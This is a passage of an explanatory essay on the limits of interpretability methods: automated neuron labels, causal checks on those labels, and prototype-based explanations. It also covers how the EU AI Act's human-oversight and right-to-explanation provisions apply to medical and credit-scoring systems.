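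Later researchers turned the label into a testable prediction. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe each neuron in GPT-2 based on example passages. GPT-4 then used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of other text. Just over 1,000 of about 307,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, and most scored much lower.

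Predicting when a neuron is active doesn't show how it affects the model's behaviour. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) therefore adds a causal test. If a neuron carries the idea in its description, changing its activation should change the model's behaviour wherever that idea matters. Even the highest-confidence GPT-4 descriptions had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or none of the expected effect.

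These results concern old models and single neurons, so they don't give the error rate of current methods. They do suggest three checks for any label that an auditor has taken from top examples. The label should hold in several collections of text, it should hold at moderate activations as well as the highest, and changing the feature should alter the model's output as the label predicts. The last check is needed because a label such as "this feature detects deception" otherwise describes only the passages that someone has read.

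### Oversight and explanation in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 deals with overseers and affected people separately. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

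A cited case could help someone interpret an output, but it can't satisfy Article 14 on its own. A radiologist can't learn from one similar mammogram how often the network fails at other hospitals, and the Emory results show that this is a serious limitation. A cited case also doesn't give anyone the power to overrule the system. If prototypes make doctors more confident in wrong predictions, as they seemed to in the lung nodule study, adding them could make automation bias worse. A provider that relied on prototypes would need to test them with users, include wrong predictions in the test, and compare the results with those of a group shown only the predictions. Warnings about doubtful outputs might help more, for example by treating a long sufficient explanation as a sign of error, as Soria and colleagues suggest.

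Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. *Beyond L2* mentions this right as a reason to develop more rigorous explanations of prototype networks.

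The right covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those for credit scoring, recruitment, public benefits and emergency triage. AI that counts as high-risk because it is part of a medical device falls under a different annex. So a patient normally could not use Article 86 to demand an explanation from a hospital that relied on a network like IAIA-BL to read a mammogram.

As adopted, the Act applied both articles from 2 August 2026 to systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, until December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. The date for Article 14 may have changed since, so it is worth checking the current consolidated text before relying on it.

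A single case would not satisfy Article 86 either. Suppose a bank refuses a loan and shows the applicant an earlier borrower with a similar income who failed to repay. The applicant still doesn't know what role the AI system played, that is, whether a loan officer reviewed the refusal or simply accepted the software's answer. The applicant also doesn't know whether income, debt or employment history decided the matter. The bank would have to explain both, and could then use the earlier borrower as an illustration.

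Article 86 of the EU's AI Act doesn't explicitly require an explanation to match the model's computation, but a ruling on an older law suggests that it should. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerned an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A borrower whom separate software picked out after the decision would not be part of that procedure. If the bank presented that borrower as the reason for the refusal, the applicant might spend an appeal arguing about someone who had no effect on the outcome.

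The applicant could still use a case differently, by pointing to someone with a lower income and higher debts who got a loan. As with legal precedent, that argument works however the software reached its answer. But other customers' files are confidential, so an applicant can seldom find such a case. An auditor or regulator with access to the bank's records could search for such cases systematically, without an explanation from the model.
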